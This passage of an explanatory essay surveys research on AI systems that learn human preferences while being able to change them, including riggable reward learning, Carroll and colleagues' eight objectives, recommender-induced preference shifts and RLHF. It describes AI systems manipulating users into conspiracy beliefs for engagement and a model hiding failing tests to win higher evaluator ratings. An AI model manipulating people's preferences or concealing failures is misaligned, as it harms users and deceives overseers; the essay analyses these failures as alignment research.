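Armstrong and colleagues' conditions cannot supply c either, because they assume that the agent's actions don't change the fact it is learning about. (A change of taste that would have happened anyway is not a problem, because it can be treated as part of the environment.) If the target is what Maya values now and c is above zero, even a perfectly accurate learner is riggable, because the assistant can change what it is estimating. If the target is what she valued before the persuasion, an accurate learner stays at 0.5. Someone has to choose the target before applying the conditions, and the conditions do not show whether her answer reports an old value or a new one.

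Models that assume fixed tastes implicitly treat apparent changes in taste as learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends films to a user who is still finding out which films they like. Because their model keeps the user's reward function fixed, it would treat a liking that the recommendations created as one the user discovered.

Persuasion by AI systems can change the preferences people report. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated several options before and after talking to an AI agent. Those who talked to manipulative agents rated the best options lower afterwards and the harmful ones higher. They rated their agents about as well as other participants rated theirs, so they seem not to have noticed the manipulation. A system that learned only from the later ratings would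 have learned what the agents had pushed. The ratings do not show whether participants had acquired false beliefs or new tastes. The experimenters could call some options harmful only because they had a standard that did not depend on the later ratings.

### Fixing the target by definition

A designer can respond by choosing such a standard in advance, for example Maya's values before she had any contact with the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the agent must instead maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write the contents itself. The process becomes uninfluenceable again if the target is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope,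 but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

Their general method is to choose a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the original process would have arrived at under that policy. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. The method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, even if the default policy is a bad one. If Maya's assistant has the default "ask her without persuading her", its target is her original answer. If it has the default "praise the mountains for a week, then ask her", its target is always mountains, and it can book them without speaking to her. Both processes are uninfluenceable, so this property is no reason to prefer the first default.

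The choice between them defines Maya's values for the assistant's purposes. Another blog post, *Learning values, or defining them?*, compares the question of whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match in which an Argentina player scored with his hand. The teapot question has an answer even if nobody finds it. Everyone already knows what happened in the match, so only the definition of winning is in doubt. The post argues that many procedures for "learning" human values define them, so people should ask whether a procedure is a good definition as well as whether it is accurate.

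Defining Maya's values as those she had before contact with the assistant protects her from its persuasion, but it also excludes changes she might welcome. If the assistant takes her to the mountains once and she comes to love them, it will keep planning for someone who prefers museums. A definition based on her original answer would also preserve her mistakes. She may have said "museums" only because she wrongly believed her knee was too weak for hiking. A definition based on her original tastes would let the assistant correct that belief but require it to separate her tastes from her beliefs.

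The assistant also has to work out what Maya would have said without its influence. If it persuaded her before anyone asked, nobody observed her original answer. A comparison group that never used the assistant could show that half of people like Maya value museums, but not whether she did before she was persuaded.

A person may not have had a single answer even before contact with the AI system. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans said that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. The figure was 73% when the survey asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union first. For people whose answer depended on the order of the questions, "their values before contact" is ambiguous until someone specifies how to ask.

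Finally, designers have to settle the definition before the system starts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who later realise they chose a poor default can correct it only if they left themselves a way to do so, and the agent could then try to influence the correction.

### Preferences that respond to the assistant

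More recent theory allows preferences to change, but changes that depend on what the assistant does have proved much harder to handle. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rounds in which a person who knows her current preference acts, and an assistant sees the action and responds. Preferences can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so the assistant cannot influence them. Under this assumption, the paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward is eventually at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved.

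Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, without the assumption, the person and the assistant in some games must keep doing worse than the best fixed pair, however long they play. Suppose there are three possible preferences, but the person has only two signals. With hindsight, a fixed code for the two most common preferences would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. An adversary who sees the earlier rounds before picking the next preference can limit the person and the assistant to an expected success rate of one half. On average, they therefore score at least a sixth of a point per round less than the fixed code would have.

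This worst case differs from persuasion because the adversary picks preferences that are hard to serve, whereas Maya's assistant would move her towards one that is easy to serve. The model also scores each round by the person's preference in that round, so if the assistant could influence Maya's preferences, it would score well by changing them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. They model a person's preferences and beliefs as separate quantities that the system can change but cannot observe, and they propose limits on how far it may shift each. To apply separate limits to Maya, the assistant would have to estimate how much of her new answer came from a change in taste and how much from a change in belief.

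If the assistant had falsely told her that the museums would be closed, correcting the claim would provide some of that information. Telling people that their blind choices of holiday had been meaningless would do much the same.

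## Eight alignment targets for people whose preferences change

Maya's assistant could serve the preferences she had before it praised the mountains, or the ones she has now. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight such targets and find that each either gives an AI system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or stops it from doing much. They treat every change in a person alike, whether it came from a new taste, a new belief or a passing mood. Some, but not all, of the failures disappear if the system can tell these kinds of change apart.

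### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' model, each of a person's possible cognitive states θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI system's actions can change both the outside world and θ. Each reward function assigns a reward to what happens in every situation, including those where the person is in a different cognitive state. Someone can therefore have a view today about how an assistant should treat him if he became a conspiracy theorist.

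Bob is in that position. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the "influenced" state for the next step, or leaves him alone, which puts him in the "natural" state. He starts in the natural state, and his ratings are:

| | Leave him alone | Show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning usually count clicks or other engagement as reward, so the user rates each step from the cognitive state he is in at the time. Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H. Showing him the theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, a total of

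−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

This is the larger total whenever the system plans at least three steps ahead. Over ten steps it is 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Natural Bob would rate the same ten steps at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without the change, influencing the person is optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

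A defender of moment-by-moment reward might reply that the numbers are wrong. If natural Bob really minds becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first step low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues see no point at which these adjustments would stop.

The objective also depends on comparing ratings across cognitive states. In another of their examples, a person in the first state rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and in the second state rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Inaction is better by 5 in both states. Yet over ten steps, a system that influences her at every step but the last earns 185, compared with 50 for inaction, because all ratings are 20 points higher in the second state. The system would be changing her because of a 20-point difference that her choices could never reveal, since adding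 the same number to every option changes neither which one is best nor how often a logit chooser picks each one.

### The eight objectives

Moment-by-moment reward is the first of the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how actions change θ, so none of the failures below comes from missing data about either.

| Objective | Which θ rates each step | Main failure | What it must know about why θ changed |
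|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's θ at that step | Favours moving people into states with higher ratings | Nothing |
| Final reward | The θ they end up with | Ignores every earlier objection | Nothing |
| Initial reward | The θ they started with | Preserves early mistakes, and can still change the person | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The θ they would have had at that step without the system | Preserves mistakes they would have kept anyway | Whether θ would have changed without the system |
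| Constrained real-time reward | Their θ at that step, but the system must leave the course of θ as it would have been | Rules out helpful influence | Whether θ would have changed without the system |
| Myopic reward | Their present θ, for the next step only | Ignores later harm, and can still influence people | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | One θ that the designer has chosen | Someone has to choose it | Which states rest on mistakes, if that is the ground for choosing |
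| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could reach; each must rate the system's policy at least as high as inaction | Often permits only inaction | Nothing |

(ParetoUD also requires that no other permitted policy would be better by one reward function and at least as good by the rest. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.)

One of the two less obvious failures is that a system serving someone's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. A system that maximises initial reward encourages him to become one and keeps him at it, although as a poet he dislikes the life and rates every step at −10.

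Planning only one step ahead does not prevent influence either. Clickbait gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will choose it. It can also be hard to tell whether a system plans only one step ahead. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked one video at a time but was designed to increase watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system can, under mild assumptions, lead to the same behaviour as long-term planning.

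Designers may have chosen one of these objectives without ever considering preference change. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to optimising real-time reward. A system that learns a user's reward function once and then optimises it over a long period comes close to optimising initial reward. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, and Carroll and colleagues present them as rough.

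### Correcting one belief and creating another

Suppose the newspaper story about the polluted bay misled Ana, so that she values ordinary fish at 0 and orders chicken, which is worth 6. If an assistant tells her the true risk, she will value fish at 8 and order it from then on. Like Bob's system, the assistant can change θ or do nothing. Over ten steps, the objectives give these totals:

| Objective | Bob: show the theories / leave him alone | Ana: tell her / stay silent |
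|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 800 / 100 | 72 / 60 |
| Final reward | 1,000 / 100 | 80 / 60 |
| Initial reward | −1,000 / 100 | 0 / 60 |
| Natural shifts reward | −1,000 / 100 | 0 / 60 |
| Myopic reward (one step) | −100 / 10 | 0 / 6 |

The two objectives that lead to telling Ana the truth also lead to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the three that protect Bob leave Ana misinformed. The same is true of the two objectives left out of the table because they work by ruling policies out. Constrained real-time reward forbids telling Ana, because she would not have learned the truth otherwise. ParetoUD forbids it because misinformed Ana rates ten fish dinners at 0 and ten chicken dinners at 60. These ratings cover only the dinners, and she might welcome the conversation itself. Privileged reward can get both cases right only if the designer picks informed Ana and natural Bob in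 advance.

Carroll and colleagues mention a different kind of objective, which rates everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct. To apply it to Bob, we need to separate his tastes from his beliefs. Suppose that his tastes never change and are:

| | The theories are true | The theories are false |
|---|---|---|
| He sees them | 100 | −100 |
| He does not see them | −100 | 10 |

If natural Bob is sure that the theories are false and influenced Bob is sure that they are true, these tastes produce the four ratings in the original example. The theories are false, so whatever Bob believes, showing them to him is worth −100 at every step and leaving him alone is worth 10. The assistant therefore no longer gains by influencing him. Likewise, fish is worth 8 to Ana whether or not she has heard the truth, so the assistant tells her. If θ contains only tastes, Bob and Ana each have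 a single reward function, and all eight objectives lead to the same behavior.

The assistant must also know the facts, or at least their probabilities. Given these tastes, showing Bob the theories would be better for him if the theories had more than about a 0.35 chance of being true.

Now suppose that influenced Bob knows the theories are false but has come to enjoy them, as other people enjoy horror films. The four ratings are the same, but they now reflect two different tastes, and correcting his beliefs changes nothing. The objectives conflict again. Real-time and final reward favour showing him the theories, privileged reward depends on the designer's choice, and the others favour leaving him alone.

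An assistant that had learned only the four ratings could not tell which Bob it was dealing with. It could show influenced Bob good evidence that the theories are false and see whether he still wants them. This test assumes that he accepts the evidence and that debunking the theories does not spoil his enjoyment of them.

### Why the model keeps beliefs and tastes together

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as what the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to the person in that state. What counts as a change of reward therefore depends on how good the technique is. Current techniques mix tastes with beliefs, moods and biases. They may infer that people like clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. This is why Carroll and colleagues write about changing cognitive states instead of changing preferences.

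They do not think this mixture is ideal. In an appendix, they say that changes in belief or hunger should generally not count as changes in reward. Someone who does not want a second breakfast has not obviously acquired a new reward function. But they see two obstacles to separating these influences.

One practical problem is that no method can infer what a person really wants from their behaviour alone, without assumptions about their biases. A researcher could instead put people in a state in which they would answer without error. Roderick Firth, one of the philosophers who have described such an ideal observer, thought that the observer would have to be omniscient.

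The other obstacle is that separating beliefs from tastes still requires judgements about what is right. A designer who models a user's beliefs separately must decide whether the system may gain by making them less accurate. She presumably wants to forbid that, but modelling beliefs separately doesn't rule it out. She could rule it out by rating outcomes according to correct beliefs, but this raises other questions, such as whose evidence determines what is correct. It also leaves open whether an assistant should tell Ana the true risk or simply order the fish for her.

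This second point is sound, but it does not make separating preference change from learning less useful. Designers who can separate the two must still choose an objective, but if they can't, any objective they choose will treat Ana's correction and Bob's deception alike.

A designer still has to choose an objective even if the problem is redescribed as one with fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any of these objectives that scores whole histories, there is an ordinary model with one fixed reward function and the same best policies. The model includes everything that has happened in its description of the present situation, as with Omar's fixed preference for cake after a day of fruit. But its reward function is built from the objective, so the designer must choose the objective first.

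### The same numbers for a personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Energised Diana rates a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects on θ. Yet many people would side with energised Diana and with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right way to treat each of them, no general objective based on the mathematical structure alone can capture it, because any objective that favours nudging Diana also favours showing Bob the theories. They acknowledge that the intuition about Diana is disputable, since she may have good reason to want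 to be left in peace.

An obvious reply is that the description is incomplete, and the model should include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could ever identify and elicit everything that matters. They think a reward-learning technique could quite plausibly produce the same numbers for two cases that call for opposite treatment.

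The reason θ changed is one of the missing facts, and in some versions of the story it is enough to decide the case. If Diana, when tired, simply underestimates how much she will enjoy the workout, she is wrong about her own tastes, and rating outcomes by correct beliefs favours the nudge. The same rule favours leaving Bob alone if he would acquire a false belief. The trainer could check by asking Diana before each workout how much she expects to enjoy it, and during the workout how much she is enjoying it. If she keeps predicting 2 out of 10 and reporting 8, a mistaken forecast is a good explanation, provided she uses the scale in the same way when tired and when energised.

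In another version, Diana has no false beliefs when she is tired. She finds being nudged miserable then, and she knows she will feel differently once she is energised. What she likes differs between the two states, so correcting her beliefs does not settle which state should count. Classifying a change as learning or as a change in preferences would not explain every difference in intuition either. If Bob merely acquired a taste for conspiracy theories and Diana a taste for exercise, many people would still object only to Bob's change, perhaps because of how the system brought it about or what the theories might do to his friendships.

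### Acting only when every reward function agrees

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids having to decide which state should count. For every reachable θ, the system's policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ. The condition compares each reward function only with itself, so it does not matter if ratings in one state run 20 points higher than in another. It extends a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who suggested that a nudge is acceptable if people judge it beneficial both before and after it.

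ParetoUD does sometimes permit influence. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to choose either career, after which Taylor will prefer that one. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would rank staying undecided last, as Taylor does now. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career, regardless of whether this would change Taylor's preferences or help Taylor discover an existing one.

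The rule permits only inaction for Bob and Diana. Most people would want this for Bob, but it leaves Diana on the couch every day and Ana misinformed. Carroll and colleagues regard this caution as the rule's main drawback. They add that if nothing a system can do is good under every reward function, its designers might ask whether to build it at all.

Part of the drawback comes from giving a veto to states that rest on false beliefs. Ana's objection to fish would disappear if she knew the true risk, so removing beliefs from θ lets the assistant help her while still respecting any real dislike. But this also removes a safeguard, because the assistant would override a well-founded objection if it wrongly thought the story about the bay was false.

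An assistant can therefore follow most of the eight objectives without asking why θ changed, and in cases like Taylor's, asking would not improve the result. When the reward functions conflict, the assistant needs to know whether one of them is based on a mistake so that it can correct Ana without deceiving Bob.

### Estimating how recommendations shift preferences

So far the designer has known every reward function. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate changing preferences from users' choices. They wanted to predict, before a new recommender was deployed, how it would change its users.

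They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and each item of content as another list x, so that the value of the item to the user is uₜ·x. The user sees a selection of items and chooses one. The main identifying assumption is that the researcher knows how preferences produce choices. In the experiments, this is a version of the logit rule:

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β · uₜ·x),

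where a larger β means less erratic choices. A neural network reads the user's past selections and choices and estimates her present preferences. The researchers train it so that these estimates, put through the choice rule, predict what she picks next. They can then simulate how she would respond to a different recommender.

Suppose half of a selection is sport and half is politics, and β is 1. A user who values sport 1 more than politics chooses sport 73% of the time. If she later chooses it 27% of the time, the method infers that the difference has fallen from 1 to −1. It would infer the same if she liked sport as much as before but chose it less because she had heard that the sport clips were fake. The study uses "preferences" to mean whatever currently drives a user's choices. The researchers expect that real users' preferences will also depend on their beliefs about the world.

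The method also requires knowing how erratic users are. If β rose from 1 to 4 while her preferences stayed the same, she would choose sport 98% of the time. A researcher who assumed that β was still 1 would conclude that she now valued sport more than politics by 4. This matters in the study because β varied between 1 and 4 depending on a user's preferences, and recommenders could increase engagement by moving users towards preferences that made them predictable. The network had the correct β for each case. The researchers also tried a somewhat inaccurate choice rule and found that the estimates remained fairly accurate, and that worse rules predicted choices less accurately. But an incorrect rule can still predict choices well, because very different planners can produce the same behaviour.

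All the users were simulated. The data consisted of 10,000 histories of ten choices each, and the simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected to be easier to satisfy. To judge a recommender, the researchers asked how much users would have valued the same content under their initial preferences and under their "natural" ones, meaning those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The totals were:

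| Recommender | Rated by preferences at the time | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans over the long term, with all three ratings as its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term planning raised engagement and produced content that users would not have valued without the recommender's influence. Including the other two ratings in the goal largely prevented this but reduced engagement somewhat. These results come from recommenders trained and judged with full access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with their estimated model instead, they gave the one that pursued engagement alone a combined score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. They still correctly ranked it below the one that included all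 the ratings, which had a true score of 15.52.

The comparison with random recommendations estimates how much the recommender shifted users' preferences, but not what kind of shift it was. A recommender would move users away from their natural preferences whether it taught them something true and useful or misled them.

### Evaluators with false beliefs

False beliefs can also affect the people who train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models, people compare a model's answers, and the training makes the answers they prefer more likely. They judge each answer after reading it, when it may already have changed what they believe. Carroll and colleagues therefore say this method resembles final reward, and they note that a model may learn to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They cite 2024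 work by Leon Lang and colleagues on this kind of deception.

Suppose a model writes a program that fails two of its ten tests. If the model reports the failures, the evaluator rates its work 6. If it hides them, she believes the program works and gives it 9, although she would give it 2 if she knew the model had hidden them. Training on her ratings teaches the model to hide failures. Her preference for working programs has not changed, so a designer who took the 9 as evidence of what she values would mistake a false belief for a preference.

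Ratings based on correct beliefs would reverse the result, with honesty earning 6 and concealment 2. To get such ratings, the designer has to know what the evaluator believed when she rated the work, or show her the test results and ask again. The second option depends on the test results being complete and on her understanding them, and it becomes less reliable as the work gets harder for her to check.

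### Two proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* separates beliefs from preferences. It also separates the system's action from the way the system presents that action, because designers control the presentation and it can influence people too.

The system tries to improve the person's well-being subject to five requirements. One of them, *epistemic integrity*, concerns beliefs that shape preferences. If bₜ is such a belief at step t, the system must not be expected to make it less accurate:

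E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ).

This requirement permits the assistant to tell Ana the true risk and forbids it to convince Bob of a false theory. It covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. Another requirement, *bounded influence*, limits how far and how fast the system may move the person's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline. The baseline could be no intervention or, for an AI tutor, a human tutor. If Bob merely came to enjoy the theories, only this kind of limit would restrain the system, and even then the system could change his taste slowly.

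Under the remaining three requirements, the system should avoid creating conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, act in ways the person will endorse at the end, and keep options open when it is unsure what the person wants. Requiring later endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since influenced Bob would endorse what happened to him. It therefore depends on the other requirements to rule out deception.

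Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their own proposal would treat Ana and Bob differently for the right reason, but only if the system can tell beliefs from preferences. They say that the system must infer both from behaviour, feedback and language, but they don't explain how. They do suggest measuring a change in preferences by comparing the choices a person would make in a fixed context. In their model the context includes the person's beliefs, so the comparison works only if those beliefs stay the same or don't affect the choice, as when Ana chooses between chicken and certified fish.

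The other proposal does not attempt the separation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each user has a list of values V, and the assistant keeps a running estimate M of them. A further list, E, contains the values that would serve the user best in her present social environment. At each step, her values change through random exploration, the influence of her neighbours, the influence of her assistant and "learning":

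change from the assistant = α(M − V), change from learning = w(E − V).

The assistant pulls her towards its record of her past values with strength α. Despite its name, the learning term changes what she values, and the model does not represent her beliefs separately.

Tomašev and colleagues show how this pull can hold people back. Suppose that the environment moves steadily at a speed v and that the assistant updates its estimate at a rate λ. A user with no neighbours then ends up behind the environment by a distance of

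v(α + λ)/(λw).

At the default values (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05) and a speed of 0.002, the distance is 0.08. Without the assistant's influence it would be 0.04. The assistant's estimate stays only 0.02 behind her own values however strong its pull is, so she could find that it understands her well and not notice that it is slowing her down.

Their remedy is for the assistant to weaken its pull when the user's values are far from E, and to update its estimate faster. This requires the assistant to know E, the standard for whether a change is an improvement. In one version of the model, E itself moves towards the population's average values. If most people came to believe conspiracy theories, those theories would become part of the standard, and someone who resisted them would count as poorly adapted. The remedy also responds to a user's distance from E whatever its cause, so it treats a user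 who has not heard the news the same as one who has heard it and still wants what she always wanted.
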